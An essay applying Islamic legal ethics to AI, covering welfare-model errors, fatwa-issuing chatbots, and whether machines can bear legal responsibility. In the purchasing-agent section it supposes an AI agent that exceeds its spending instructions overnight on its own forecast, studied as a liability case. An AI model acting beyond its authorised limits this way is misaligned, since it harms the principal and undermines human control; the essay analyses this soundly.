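*A Utilitarian Islamic Jurist* classes al-Shatibi with the English utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill because he too judged actions by the general good, but the differences it describes make the label rather misleading. Bentham and Mill thought anyone can recognise benefit from their own pleasure and pain, whereas al-Shatibi thought people need revelation to recognise it fully, because the most important benefits come in the afterlife. He based morality on God's command and saw happiness as a gift that follows obedience. He also relied on rewards in the afterlife to explain why selfish people should put others first.

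For AI, the biggest practical difference is what gets counted. A utilitarian would count the fun that users get from an AI betting adviser, while a jurist would leave it out because the Quran condemns gambling. The ranks also limit trade-offs, so a slightly faster service for a million people cannot justify letting a few starve. Within a rank, however, al-Shatibi did consider the number of people affected. He held that one life must give way to many, and that the authorities may confiscate goods in times of scarcity.

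The objectives also differ from rights. People can usually waive a right, but the ban on wine protects the intellect of even a willing drinker. By the same reasoning, an AI companion that damaged its users' judgement could fail the test even if they had consented. The protection of religion is even less like a modern right, since many classical jurists used it to justify punishing Muslims who left the faith, a punishment that freedom of religion forbids.

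### A welfare model, step by step

Suppose a ministry offers poor families a one-off food grant of RM300. It receives 10,000 applications, of which 9,000 are genuine and 1,000 fraudulent. An AI model would refuse 800 of the fraudulent applications and 450 of the genuine ones. Caseworkers could check all 1,250 refusals at RM60 each. They would reverse 400 of the wrongful refusals but also let 100 frauds through.

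| Policy | Frauds stopped | Genuine applicants refused | Saving compared with paying everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay everyone | 0 | 0 | RM0 |
| Model decides alone | 800 | 450 | RM375,000 |
| Caseworkers check refusals | 700 | 50 | RM150,000 |

A jurist could reason as follows, using the main conditions that AbuTaleb and colleagues set for this kind of balancing:

1. Look for a text that settles the matter. The Quran forbids taking property wrongfully and commands support for the poor, but it doesn't say whether a statistical model may decide who gets a grant.
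2. Establish the facts. The model is right about 800 of its 1,250 refusals, or 64 per cent, so more than a third of the people it refuses are honest. The jurist also needs to know whether they have other food.
3. Identify the goods. Fraud damages public property. A wrongful refusal endangers life if a family goes hungry.
4. Rank them. The grant is a necessity for a family with nothing to eat and a need for one that could borrow. A quicker decision is only a refinement.
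5. Apply the harm maxim. Here it doesn't decide the case, because stopping fraud also prevents harm. The jurist has to choose the lesser harm, and life outranks property, so the model should not decide alone.
6. Look for a way to avoid both harms. With caseworkers, wrongful refusals fall from 450 to 50, and the ministry still stops 700 frauds.
7. Consider the consequences. Caseworkers may start to approve whatever the model suggests, and honest families may stop applying if they hear that the ministry treats people like them as cheats.

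This jurist would require the checks. They cost the ministry RM225,000 more than letting the model decide alone: RM120,000 in grants to the 400 families, RM30,000 lost to fraud and RM75,000 for the caseworkers. A utilitarian could agree, but only if a ringgit is worth nearly twice as much to a poor family as to the ministry (leaving aside what the fraudsters gain). The jurist's reasoning is simpler because it doesn't need this comparison, but if life always outranks property, the ministry should pay for checks at almost any price, which no ministry can afford.

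A second competent jurist might start from the fixed budget. Suppose the ministry spends whatever it saves on verified poor families on a waiting list. If the model decides alone, the RM375,000 saved would pay for 1,250 of these families. Even with 450 poor families wrongly refused, the ministry would feed 800 more than if it paid every applicant. With caseworkers, it would feed only 450 more. Life is now at stake on both sides, and al-Shatibi's preference for the many supports letting the model decide alone.

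The first jurist could reply with two cases from al-Ghazali. Al-Ghazali allowed an army to kill Muslim captives whom the enemy was using as a shield, if the whole community would otherwise perish. But he did not allow passengers on a sinking boat to throw one person overboard to save the rest, because the passengers are not the whole community. The waiting list is more like the boat, although refusing a grant is far less serious than drowning someone.

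The two might also disagree about evidence. One could treat the model's output only as a reason to investigate, while the other might accept 64 per cent as enough to withhold public money. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) suggests that Islamic law may need a new doctrine for when probabilistic machine outputs are sufficient and how much weight they carry. If the grant came from *zakat*, the obligatory alms, a jurist could also argue that wrongly refusing poor applicants withholds money that already belongs to them, because the Quran names the poor among the recipients of *zakat*.

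### Academic frameworks

Scholars disagree about how much of this reasoning should depend on consequences. Elmahjub (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, argues for pluralist benchmarking, which means judging AI by standards drawn from several ethical traditions instead of mainly Western ones. Elmahjub finds two readings of maslahah in Islamic thought. The utility-based reading favours AI that increases welfare, while the duty-based reading denies that adding up consequences is enough. In the welfare example, the first jurist is closer to the duty reading and the second to the utility reading. Accepting both readings is fair to the tradition, but a developer who needs a pass mark would still have to choose between them.

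Amana Raquib and co-authors combined the objectives with virtue ethics in 2022. They would judge an AI system partly by the character it encourages in its users and makers, and would ask why anyone needs it before asking how to make it safe. For example, they class faster diagnosis as a refinement and a patient's life as a necessity, so hospitals should not adopt an AI tool merely for speed if it puts patients at more risk than a human doctor would.

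Raquib and co-authors are less convincing on self-driving cars. They doubt that fewer accidents would be enough to justify the technology, because driving can also teach responsibility and empathy. They place the virtues under the objective of religion, which al-Shatibi ranked above life. A strict reader could conclude that drivers' characters matter more than road deaths, though they do not argue this themselves.

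Raquib criticised Elmahjub's approach in *Commentary on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023). Elmahjub's reply, *Navigating the Intersections of AI and Islamic Ethics*, lists the meaning of maslahah first among the points in dispute. The others are how to understand AI across disciplines, how to represent standard Islamic values, and how to apply jurisprudence to the technology.

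In December 2023, *Exploring Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence Research for Islamic Ethical Guidelines*, a literature review by Nawi, Khamis and colleagues from Malaysia and Brunei, recommended the objectives of Islamic law as the standard for AI research. It concluded that a credible framework still had to be built. Several groups in Malaysia and Indonesia have since tried to build one.

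Mustapha, Abdul Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Islamic Perspectives on AI and Cybersecurity*, designed a framework for security systems that detect and block attacks automatically. Nine experts in Islamic law, cybersecurity, AI ethics and technology policy discussed and rated it using a structured method called the nominal group technique. Agreement on the framework's parts ranged from 77.8 to 88.9 per cent, above the 70 per cent threshold. These ratings suggest that specialists find the framework reasonable, but they are not evidence that it would prevent errors such as locking an innocent customer out of a bank account.

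Zulkepli and colleagues at Universiti Malaya based their 2026 framework for Islamic finance on legal texts, academic literature and regulatory guidelines. They discuss products already in use, including the investment service Wahed Invest and a chatbot at Bank Islam Malaysia. They think AI could use records such as utility payments to help people without a credit history get financing. But they warn that unpredictable AI decisions may introduce *gharar*, the excessive uncertainty that Islamic law forbids in contracts. This could affect whether a contract is valid as well as whether it is fair.

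The Indonesian framework on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) comes from a university informatics department in Bandung. In *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse*, Uriawan, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten sources published between 2018 and 2025 and did no experiments. They add honour to the five goods, as some jurists had done centuries earlier, because a fake video can ruin someone's reputation without costing them any money. They recommend that the law recognise psychological and reputational harm, that those who govern the technology follow principles of justice, trustworthiness and transparency, and that schools and others teach people to verify what they see. Honour fits this harm better than property or lineage, although secular defamation and privacy laws already protect much the same interest.

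Other scholars have applied Islamic ethics to specific types of AI systems. *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms* (Elmahjub and Qadir, 2023) compares Islamic and Western approaches to what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. AbuTaleb and colleagues examine the use of AI to issue fatwas. Kadous (2026) comes closer to a real product by applying Sunni scholarship to Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave.

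None of these methods involves running an AI system and measuring whether its decisions meet the objectives. A ministry could do this for a welfare model without much difficulty by following up a sample of refused applicants and recording how many had genuine claims, how many had to borrow money and how many went without food.

### How Muslims in Bandung reason about AI

Anthropological fieldwork in Indonesia suggests that few people reason through ranks and maxims in this way. For *Between Code and Creed* (2025), Daphne Wong-A-Foe of Leiden University spent 14 months between 2022 and 2024 in Bandung, Yogyakarta, Jakarta and West Sumatra. She observed people's daily activities, interviewed them and ran focus groups. Participants included Islamic scholars, computer science teachers and students, entrepreneurs, policymakers and ordinary users. She then drew themes from the material and presented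 an extended abstract at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

Her cases come from one part of Bandung. At the Institut Teknologi Bandung, two computer science lecturers, both devout Muslims, kept religion out of their teaching on AI ethics. One of them, who also advises the government on AI policy, said that a harmful system is harmful whether or not the judgement comes from religion. The other preferred fairness, transparency and human rights as more universal standards, and worried that religious traditions might reinforce bias.

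The director of the Salman Mosque wanted a dialogue between religion and AI, but on religious terms. He warned that AI could become a "false idol" and said that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. Still, he preferred to judge each use of AI separately rather than reject it altogether. In nearby cafés, a psychology student described technological progress as serving maslahah but treated her own faith as private. An engineering student from an Islamic university used Quranic ethics in her AI projects.

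Wong-A-Foe calls this movement between secular, Islamic and national ideas "ethical in-betweenness". She found that concepts such as maslahah often lead to the same outcomes as secular principles such as fairness, though people justify them differently. The lecturer's role as a government adviser matters especially for policy because it shows how a devout official might write secular rules without feeling any conflict.

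The abstract is too short to show how common each view is. It does not report how many people Wong-A-Foe interviewed, and its examples come from a mosque, a leading technical university and student cafés, so they reveal little about factory workers or farmers. Wong-A-Foe, a non-Muslim of Indonesian heritage, notes that other Muslims may dispute the theological claims she heard, and that Islamic ethics can also justify exclusion in some settings. She recommends using Islamic ethics to complement other frameworks rather than replace them.

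### Are the objectives too elastic?

Critics can argue that the five goods of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property are broad enough to support any principle a regulator already likes. Some frameworks support this criticism. *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective* (Kannike and Fahm, 2025) uses the objectives and other Islamic concepts to support fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. Mustapha and colleagues translate Islamic values into a very similar list, and neither framework adds much to the OECD principles.

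Medical ethics has had this problem for longer. Padela, a physician and bioethicist, compared several modern versions of the objectives and found that they differ even on basic points. Omar Hasan Kasule ranks religion above life but redefines religion as worship, which medicine protects by keeping people healthy enough to pray. The Malaysian scholar Shaikh Mohd Saifuddeen ranks life above religion. He also writes that a technology is impermissible if it endangers any of the five goods, which would make a ranking unnecessary. Gamal Eldin Attia expands the list to 24 objectives covering the individual, the family, the Muslim community and humanity.

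Padela tested these approaches on the hypothetical case of a woman declared brain-dead 19 weeks into her pregnancy. Kasule's version at first fairly clearly favors keeping her on life support until the fetus can survive, because life and procreation outrank the cost. After the birth, the answer depends on whether brain death counts as death, which jurists dispute and the objectives don't settle. Padela concludes that the models are still too undeveloped to guide clinical decisions.

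Defenders of the test can point to its ranks, which the OECD principles lack. The OECD's commitments to fairness and accountability both apply to the welfare example, but neither gives the ministry a way to weigh a family going hungry against the loss of RM300. To use the ranks, the ministry would at least have to find out how badly each mistake hurts people.

The method can also reach a conclusion that secular principles would not. AbuTaleb and colleagues would let AI retrieve settled rulings and help scholars with research, but they would forbid it to issue fatwas independently, a ban that the OECD principles do not contain. They would keep the ban even if developers could prevent major errors, because relying on machines might weaken the relationship between believers and scholars.

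However, this conclusion depends on where they rank access to guidance. They call it a refinement, though they acknowledge that many Muslims in places with few scholars would have no guidance without AI. Another jurist could reasonably call it a need and allow fatwas that a scholar reviews afterwards. So the elasticity objection succeeds against frameworks that only match Islamic terms to existing principles, but it is weaker against those that rank specific harms and explain the ranking, because critics can dispute each step.

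### Who decides?

Muslims disagree about who should apply the objectives of Islamic law. AbuTaleb and colleagues warn non-specialists not to draw conclusions from their framework alone. Kasule's version, by contrast, is popular in medical schools across the Muslim world, where future doctors use it to learn to reason for themselves. Reformists such as Tariq Ramadan want natural and social scientists to help define the objectives. Padela explains that jurists can use the objectives to choose between rulings reached by traditional methods, or to answer questions that scripture doesn't address. Using them as an independent source of law is much more controversial.

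Differences between schools of Islamic law, and between the institutions that interpret it, add to the disagreement. The fatwa committees of two Malaysian states could reach opposite views of the welfare model, as could MUI and Nahdlatul Ulama in Indonesia. According to *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), Malaysian scholars recommend that AI systems state which school they follow or give answers from several sources. That works for a chatbot, because the user can read several answers, but a welfare office must either pay the grant or refuse it.

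Defenders can answer that disagreement is normal in law and that judges also differ over what fairness requires. Kadous draws on the classical distinction between *ijma*, consensus among scholars, and *ikhtilaf*, legitimate disagreement. A regulator could use this distinction by making only the agreed points compulsory. Scholars agree that the poor should be fed and that fraud is wrong, but the ministry would still have to decide the harder question of how many mistakes it may accept to stop fraud.

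A more serious problem for a government is that non-Muslims have no recognised role in deciding how the five goods are ranked or what counts as a benefit. In its classical form, the method ranks religion above life, and it treats scripture as the final authority on benefit. Christians and Hindus can still agree that life and property deserve protection. Al-Shatibi claimed that every society protects the five goods, and Padela reports that supporters consider the objectives well suited to interfaith discussion.

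AbuTaleb and colleagues propose committees of scholars and technical experts for AI tools in religious settings, where users have chosen an Islamic service. A Hindu family that needs the welfare grant, however, cannot apply elsewhere. If the ministry defended a wrongful refusal by citing a jurist's ranking of benefits, the family could dispute the error rate but would have no standing to dispute the ranking.

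## Whether a machine can hold responsibility in Islamic thought

A jurist can use the objectives of Islamic law to decide which of a welfare model's mistakes are worst, but those objectives don't settle who is responsible for them. Most Islamic jurists who have written on AI agree that the model itself cannot be held responsible. Their usual argument is strong for questions of sin but weaker for disputes about money.

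### Duty, capacity and trust

*Taklif* is the state of being bound by God's commands and answerable for obeying them, and a person in that state is a *mukallaf*. *Taklif* depends on *'aql* (intellect), the power to understand a command and tell right from wrong. Acts of worship also need *niyyah* (intention), so someone who goes without food all day for a blood test has not fasted. The Prophet taught, in a well-known hadith (a report of his words or deeds), that actions are judged by intentions.

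Ahliyyah, or legal capacity, is a wider concept. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 261 (6/26) The Effect of psychological Illness on Legal aptitude* (2025) defines it as a person's competence to bear rights and obligations and to act validly. The resolution divides it into capacity for obligation, which means holding rights and owing duties, and capacity for performance, which requires the intellect to understand a command and the physical ability to carry it out.

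People acquire these capacities gradually. *The Legal Capacity (Al-Ahliyyah) of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Jurisprudential Perspective* (Sitiris and Busari, 2024) explains that a foetus can inherit but cannot owe anything. A person has full capacity for obligation from birth but gains full capacity for performance only at maturity.

An amanah is a trust placed in someone who must answer for it. In Quran 33:72, God offers "the trust" to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which decline it out of fear. Humankind accepts it, and God calls humankind unjust and ignorant. Many classical commentators understood this trust as taklif, the obligation to follow God's commands. On that reading, power alone does not make something answerable, since the mountains are powerful too. In everyday legal use, an agent holds a client's money as an amanah and has to repay a loss only if the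 agent was careless or disobeyed instructions.

Legal capacity can exist without moral answerability. A man who rolls over in his sleep and breaks his neighbour's jar has not sinned, but he owes the price of the jar. A company can own a warehouse and lose a lawsuit, yet it cannot repent, as Malaysia's Chief Justice pointed out in the SIS Forum case. So even if an AI system is incapable of sin, it could in principle have a fund in its name to pay for damage.

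### The standard argument

The usual case against machine responsibility runs as follows:

1. Nobody is answerable before God without intellect, intention and free choice.
2. AI systems have none of these.
3. AI systems are therefore not answerable.
4. Someone must answer for the harm they cause.
5. Responsibility therefore stays with the people who build, run and use them.

*Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam* (Ashaari, Mohd Subri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 33 papers on AI that scholars from 20 countries wrote for the Doha session in May 2025. The eight papers that concentrated on legal capacity all denied that AI can be mukallaf. These are the opinions of individual scholars, one of whom, Irwan Mohd Subri, is also an author of the review.

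The first premise need not limit responsibility to humans. Muslims traditionally believe that God's commands also bind the jinn, invisible beings created from fire, so a creature can be answerable without being human if God has addressed it. On this version of the argument, better technology could not make a machine responsible, because engineers cannot extend God's address to a new kind of being. Ashaari and colleagues come close to this position when they write that even a general AI, able to reason and learn much as people do, would have no spirit and no religious duty. Although a believer may find this argument conclusive, a regulator who answers to citizens of several religions could hardly rely on it.

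The second premise is harder to defend, starting with intellect. The test for mental illness in the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's resolution is whether patients can understand, discern and control their actions. Current AI agents can explain a contract, spot a clause that would hurt their client, and stop when they learn that a purchase is illegal. A court that looked only at conduct might struggle to explain why such an agent fails the test while a mildly confused adult passes.

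Saparwadi, Priyono and Setyowati (2026), in *Determining Legal Status and Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence System*, reply with the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle imagined a person who gives fluent answers in Chinese by following rules for arranging the symbols, without understanding them. If he was right, good answers don't prove understanding. They don't prove it in people either, but courts presume it. Under the Doha resolution, a mentally ill adult remains fully accountable until a competent authority shows otherwise. Machines get no such presumption, which is reasonable because jurists know from their own case that humans understand. But nobody has demonstrated that machines lack understanding, so the premise that they do depends on who has the burden of proof.

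What counts as intention depends on the kind of act. An AI agent that pursues a goal through fifty steps has something like a purpose, but not the intention to worship God. *AI, Authority, and Intention in Religious Decision Making*, an essay from Singapore's Islamic council (MUIS), describes a conversation about the call to prayer. Muslims who hear the call over a loudspeaker can assume that the person behind it had the right intention. The essayist's conversation partner saw no such assurance with ChatGPT, which learned from a mix of sources, including books, Wikipedia and Reddit. This is a good reason not to let a chatbot lead prayers, but it has little bearing on whether a chatbot can make an ordinary purchase, such as buying rice.

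As for choice, Saparwadi and colleagues write that AI only carries out its creator's or user's instructions. That describes older software better than current models, which learn from data and sometimes surprise their developers. Even if training fully determined what a model did, a theologian of the Ash'ari school, to which most Southeast Asian Muslims belong, couldn't excuse the model for that reason alone. Ash'aris hold that God creates every human act, but that people "acquire" their acts and answer for them.

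Ashaari and colleagues complain that most of the papers discuss "AI" without separating narrow systems, such as spam filters, from general ones. They consider the narrow case easy and the general case still speculative. An agent that negotiates and signs orders on its own fits neither description well, and it is the kind of system companies are now most likely to argue about in court.

### Children, animals and endowments

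The fourth premise, that someone must answer for every harm, is not quite true in classical law. According to another hadith, no compensation is due for an injury caused by an animal. Jurists limited this rule to animals that nobody was controlling or should have been controlling, but they accepted that some losses go uncompensated. They also had long experience with beings and institutions that cause harm or hold property without being answerable to God.

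| Case | Can it own property or owe debts? | Is it answerable before God? | Who usually pays for damage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young child | Yes | No | The child's own estate or the guardian; jurists differ |
| Adult whose illness removes understanding | Yes | No, while the illness lasts | The adult's own estate, which a guardian manages |
| Animal | No | No | The owner or handler, if in control or negligent |
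| Endowment (waqf) | Yes, in modern accounts | No | The endowment, or its trustee if at fault |
| Public treasury | Yes | No | The treasury |

Under Islamic law, children and the insane can owe money without being morally to blame, but neither is a good model for AI. Jurists protect a child's property because the child is a person with interests, who will normally grow up to manage it. The user of an AI purchasing agent is not there to protect the agent. Saparwadi and colleagues cite the Quranic verse that has a guardian dictate a contract for a debtor who cannot do so (2:282), but that guardian is helping the incapable party, whereas an AI agent would be an incapable party helping someone else.

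Animals are a closer match for AI systems. Two of the Doha papers, by Ahmad al-Haddad of the United Arab Emirates and al-Hasan Jara of Benin, compare an AI system to a riding animal, whose rider pays for the harm it does under his control. When a camel wrecked a garden, the Prophet ruled that garden owners should guard their land by day and that livestock owners should pay for what their animals damage at night. The loss fell on whoever should have been keeping watch. By that reasoning, a company that leaves an AI agent trading overnight with nobody monitoring it is in the same position as an owner whose camel does damage at night.

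The rule on camels divides losses between an owner and a neighbour. Because a camel has no human designer, the rule doesn't address the liability of a developer whose training decisions made an AI system dangerous.

The waqf and the treasury hold property without having a mind. A founder might dedicate a shop so that its rent supports a school for centuries after the founder's death, and the trustee can borrow on the endowment's behalf. The treasury receives the estates of people who die without heirs. If an owner doesn't need a mind, a jurist can't deny an AI system ownership merely because it lacks one.

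### The case for limited legal personality

Sitiris and Busari, of the International Islamic University Malaysia, conclude that an AI robot lacks the traits needed for natural legal capacity but can have an artificial personality of a kind that Islamic law already accepts. They combine this artificial personality with vicarious liability, under which one party pays for another's wrongs.

Mohamad Akram Laldin, a Malaysian scholar of Islamic finance, was more tentative in his Doha paper. As Ashaari and colleagues summarise it, he set out three possibilities: AI has no legal capacity, has a limited capacity for obligation, or might reach capacity for performance in some settings. The law might then recognise what AI does in managing assets or carrying out automated contracts, but not in matters that require intention and moral awareness. Responsibility would still rest, in layers, on the creators,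 owners, users and developers.

Giving AI agents legal personality could help injured customers. If every commercial agent had to come with its own insured fund, a customer could claim from the fund before the companies settled who was at fault.

Ashaari and colleagues criticize the comparison of AI to a company or institution because an AI system, unlike these, neither represents people nor has a structure of responsibility. In his Doha paper, Shawki Allam, a former Grand Mufti of Egypt, rejected outright the idea that AI has the capacity to hold responsibility and saw no room for new legal reasoning on the question.

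Saparwadi and colleagues add two objections. The first is that a machine recognised as a legal subject would acquire rights to worship, vote and go to school. This objection fails because an endowment is a legal subject and has none of these rights. The second objection, that people would use the machine's legal personality to escape responsibility, is serious. A company could place its riskiest agent in a legal shell holding RM10,000, leaving victims only that sum to share.

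Vicarious liability would stop people from using a robot's legal personality to escape liability, but it would also remove most of the reason for granting that personality. Sitiris and Busari imagine a man suing a humanoid robot for an injury and ask how the robot could respond to the claim or answer questions about it. In practice, a human or a company would have to file the defence, explain the design and pay, so naming the robot as the defendant would add very little.

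The question remains open in Islamic law. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) endorses none of these positions and recommends a study on legal personality for AI. Malaysia and Indonesia have less freedom on this point than the Academy's jurists, since both supported the UNESCO Recommendation, which advises against giving AI legal personality.

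### A purchasing agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose a rice wholesaler in Penang subscribes to an AI purchasing agent. A platform company runs the service using a model trained by a developer abroad. The wholesaler tells the agent to buy 1,000 sacks for at most RM100 each. Overnight the agent predicts a shortage and orders 1,500 sacks at RM110, which comes to RM165,000. The shortage never happens and the price falls to RM90. The wholesaler keeps 1,000 sacks and resells 500 for RM45,000. It has therefore spent RM120,000 on the sacks it kept, a loss of RM20,000 against the RM100,000 it authorised.

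Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues hold in *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption* that AI has no legal capacity, so responsibility for autonomous transactions stays with accountable people or legal entities. This leaves three candidates for that responsibility.

A jurist would first ask whether the wholesaler and the seller have a contract. Saparwadi and colleagues explain that Hanafi jurists treat offer and acceptance as the only essential element of a contract, so the program can be treated as conveying consent that the humans gave earlier. Most other jurists also treat the parties as essential, so if a program placed the order, they would have to regard the wholesaler as the buyer and the program as the wholesaler's instrument. On either view, though, the wholesaler consented to 1,000 sacks at RM100, not to 1,500 at RM110.

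*Wakalah*, the law of agency, is the natural doctrine to apply. Saparwadi and colleagues favour restricted agency, in which the principal delegates a specific task within set limits and is bound by what the agent does within them. They admit that a classical agent needs intellect, and suggest accepting "functional *tamyiz*" (discernment) instead, meaning the ability to check the terms of a deal and reject what doesn't fit them. An agent that can do this reliably would be useful whatever jurists called it. But the rice agent failed to do this, so it lacked functional *tamyiz* when the wholesaler needed it.

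If a human buyer had ignored the limits, classical jurists would generally have treated the purchase as his own, unless the wholesaler chose to approve it. He would own the rice and owe the seller RM165,000. The law of agency's main remedy against a disobedient agent is to make the agent pay, which fails here because the AI system can neither own rice nor owe money.

Saparwadi and colleagues suggest that a principal may escape liability when the AI acts unforeseeably and breaks its coded limits. In that case the seller, who did nothing wrong, takes back rice worth RM30,000 less than the agreed price. Elsewhere they contradict this, arguing that an owner bears all losses the AI causes and citing the maxim that whoever benefits from a thing must also bear its risk. The maxim gives the fairer result, because the wholesaler would presumably have kept the profit if the shortage had come.

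Saparwadi and colleagues prefer to compare AI to a slave whom a master authorised to trade. The slave could make binding contracts, and they say the master answered for all the debts. Classical law was less uniform. Hanafi jurists allowed creditors to have the slave sold, so the master could lose the slave but did not normally have to pay from his other wealth. Applied to AI, this would limit the wholesaler's risk to the agent and whatever was in its trading account, which is nearly the opposite of full liability. The slave was also a human being with an intellect and religious duties. Saparwadi and colleagues recognise this by classing the comparison as a weaker analogy, although they had earlier called it an analogy of equal strength.

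A simpler solution is to treat the platform company as the agent and the AI as its tool. The company can own rice, owe money and hold the wholesaler's funds as an amanah (trust). It breached that trust by exceeding the instructions, so it has to pay. A wholesaler that runs a freely available model on its own computers has to bear the loss itself, like anyone whose own equipment goes wrong, because nobody else was acting for it.

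Daman, the law of compensation, applies to people outside the contract, such as the developer. Abdul Majeed (2024), in *The impact of artificial intelligence (AI) in felony on oneself and money*, lists four grounds for liability: possession, a direct act, indirect causation and a condition in a contract. After an accident, she would hold liable whichever of the rider, the maker and the lessor was negligent. In several of the Doha papers, the maker is similarly liable for defects and the user for carelessness. In the rice case, who is liable depends on what went wrong.

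| What went wrong | Who pays the RM20,000 | Ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wholesaler switched off the spending cap | Wholesaler | Careless use |
| The platform promised to block orders above the limit and didn't | Platform | Broken condition |
| The developer knew that the model overrode price limits and told nobody | Developer | Causation through a defect |
| All three took reasonable care | Unclear | No fault |

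The case in the last row is the hard one. Under the classical rule, someone who causes damage directly must pay even without fault, but someone who causes it indirectly must pay only if at fault. Here the agent placed the order, and the humans were involved only indirectly. If the agent counts as the direct actor, nobody has to compensate the wholesaler.

The Jordanian scholar Muhammad Nuh al-Qudah, writing about mistaken fatwas, avoids this kind of gap by classing the humans as the direct actors and the AI as only a technical cause. This provides someone to pay, but it reverses the ordinary meaning of "direct actor" and "cause", since everyone at the wholesaler was asleep when the order went out.

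Dividing fault among several parties is no easier. Ashaari and colleagues recommend looking at each party's control, ability to foresee the risk, and benefit. Here the developer had the most control over how the model weighs instructions, the platform was best placed to foresee overspending, and the wholesaler stood to gain. The three factors point to different parties, and no formula converts them into shares of RM20,000.

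Saparwadi and colleagues propose *kafalah* (a guarantee by a third party) and *takaful* (mutual insurance) for cases with several parties. A takaful pool that every platform paid into could cover losses that are nobody's fault. This is probably the best answer available, but someone has to set up the pool and decide who must join. Saparwadi and colleagues also point out that Indonesian legislation still treats an "electronic agent" as a passive device that follows human instructions, so the courts there would have little relevant law to apply.

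### The machine as mufti

A mufti's mistake can lead a believer to pray wrongly or to stay in a marriage that has already ended under Islamic law. Classical jurists therefore cared about who gave the answer as well as whether it was right. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century jurist of the Shafi'i school, which predominates in Malaysia and Indonesia, required a mufti to be mukallaf (accountable for his actions under Islamic law), Muslim, trustworthy and of sound mind, as well as learned. An AI system does not meet this standard, regardless of its knowledge.

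Nahdlatul Ulama gave a different reason when it ruled on the question at its national conference of scholars in Jakarta on 18–20 September 2023. According to ANTARA's *AI dan pentingnya generasi digital non radikalis*, Hasan Nuri Hidayatullah, who chaired the commission on current legal problems, announced that Muslims may ask AI about religion but that following its answers as guidance is *haram* (forbidden). He explained that AI might surpass humans in intelligence, but that the truth of its answers could not yet be guaranteed. He also thought the answers were biased because non-Muslims make the systems.

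The word "yet" (*belum*) matters because a ruling that machines are unreliable so far depends on facts that can change. If a system came to answer questions about prayer and divorce as accurately as the best muftis, Nahdlatul Ulama's stated reason would be much weaker. Al-Nawawi's condition would be unaffected, because a ruling that machines cannot be qualified does not depend on how accurate they are.

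Akmal argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Islamic Fatwa* that machines cannot be qualified to issue fatwas because they have no intentionality, moral awareness or legal responsibility. On this view, AI may search for evidence and map scholars' opinions, but the final ruling belongs to the mufti. AbuTaleb and colleagues likewise propose banning independent AI fatwas.

Billah (2023), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Fatwas*, uses both kinds of reason. Billah compared answers from ChatGPT and Google Bard with fatwas from Nahdlatul Ulama and Muhammadiyah, and concluded that the technology could not yet reason as a mufti does. That finding concerns the chatbots of 2023 and is weak evidence about current ones. Billah's main objection, however, was that nobody can vouch for the credibility and authority of the output. Better models would help only with the credibility.

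Other institutions and their members have mostly taken less formal positions:

- **MUI:** its "digital jihad" warning of July 2026 was only advice. Ma'ruf Amin, a former MUI chairman who was then Indonesia's vice president, had already said in January 2024 that AI is "just a tool" and cannot make a fatwa (VOI's *Vice President* (2024)). He was giving his own view.
- **Muhammadiyah:** an opinion piece on PWMU.CO, a news site linked to the movement, welcomes AI as a partner in *ijtihad* (independent legal reasoning) but not as a replacement for scholars. It is not a ruling of the movement.
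- **Malaysia:** Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* would allow AI to support a mufti but never to assume the mufti's authority. This is an academic opinion, not a gazetted fatwa.
- **International Islamic Fiqh Academy:** its resolution permits AI in general, on six conditions. AI must have a lawful purpose, bring benefit and prevent harm, not insult religions, protect information and rights, threaten nobody's security, and be used honestly and transparently. The resolution does not mention fatwas, although one of the Doha papers called AI fatwas invalid without human supervision.

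Of these positions, only Nahdlatul Ulama's is a formal ruling on taking religious guidance from AI. Hidayatullah reported a recommendation, consistent with the ruling's reasoning, that the organisation's scholars and members build their own AI, free of interests that conflict with Sunni teaching, and that people with the authority to give fatwas supply the content.

If a system only retrieved those scholars' fatwas, the believer would still be following a human mufti. A language model that composed a new answer from the same fatwas would go beyond what the scholars had approved. The recommendation, as ANTARA reports it, doesn't distinguish between the two, but anyone building the system would have to.

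### An answerable human at each decision

Nearly all these scholars, including most of those open to legal personality for AI, want a human or an institution to answer for what an AI system does. A human cannot approve every answer from a chatbot that gives a million a day. A named person or company could instead accept responsibility in advance for a defined class of decisions, and a human could approve anything outside it. The rice agent could then buy the first 1,000 sacks by itself, but would need the wholesaler's approval to buy more.

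Part of this is a duty for companies, which must record who authorised what and enforce spending limits outside the model. The rest is an alignment target for the agent, which should stay within its instructions, ask when they don't cover a situation, and never treat its own forecast as permission. A religious chatbot built to the same standard would name the scholar behind each ruling, be truthful about its sources, and refer new questions to a mufti.

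ASEAN's guide warns against the habit of approving whatever a system suggests, which is a moral problem here as well as a practical one. Kannike and Fahm fear that people will grow complacent and hand their ethical responsibilities over to algorithms. A mufti who signs 500 machine-drafted fatwas in an afternoon has probably judged very few of them, though he is answerable for them all. To avoid this, the wholesaler's manager would need to see the agent's reasons and have time to refuse.

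Companies also cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI made its own choice. The same position appears outside Islamic thought. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and Malaysia's digital minister has promised a similar rule in the AI Governance Bill. The Islamic discussion differs more in who bears the duties. Secular AI rules mostly place them on developers and deployers, but Nahdlatul Ulama's prohibition applies to the believer who acts on the AI's answer. Under that ruling, a Muslim would do wrong by relying on a company's chatbot to decide whether a divorce was valid, even if the company had followed every recommendation in Malaysia's AIGE.

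## Honesty and verification in Islamic ethics, applied to AI

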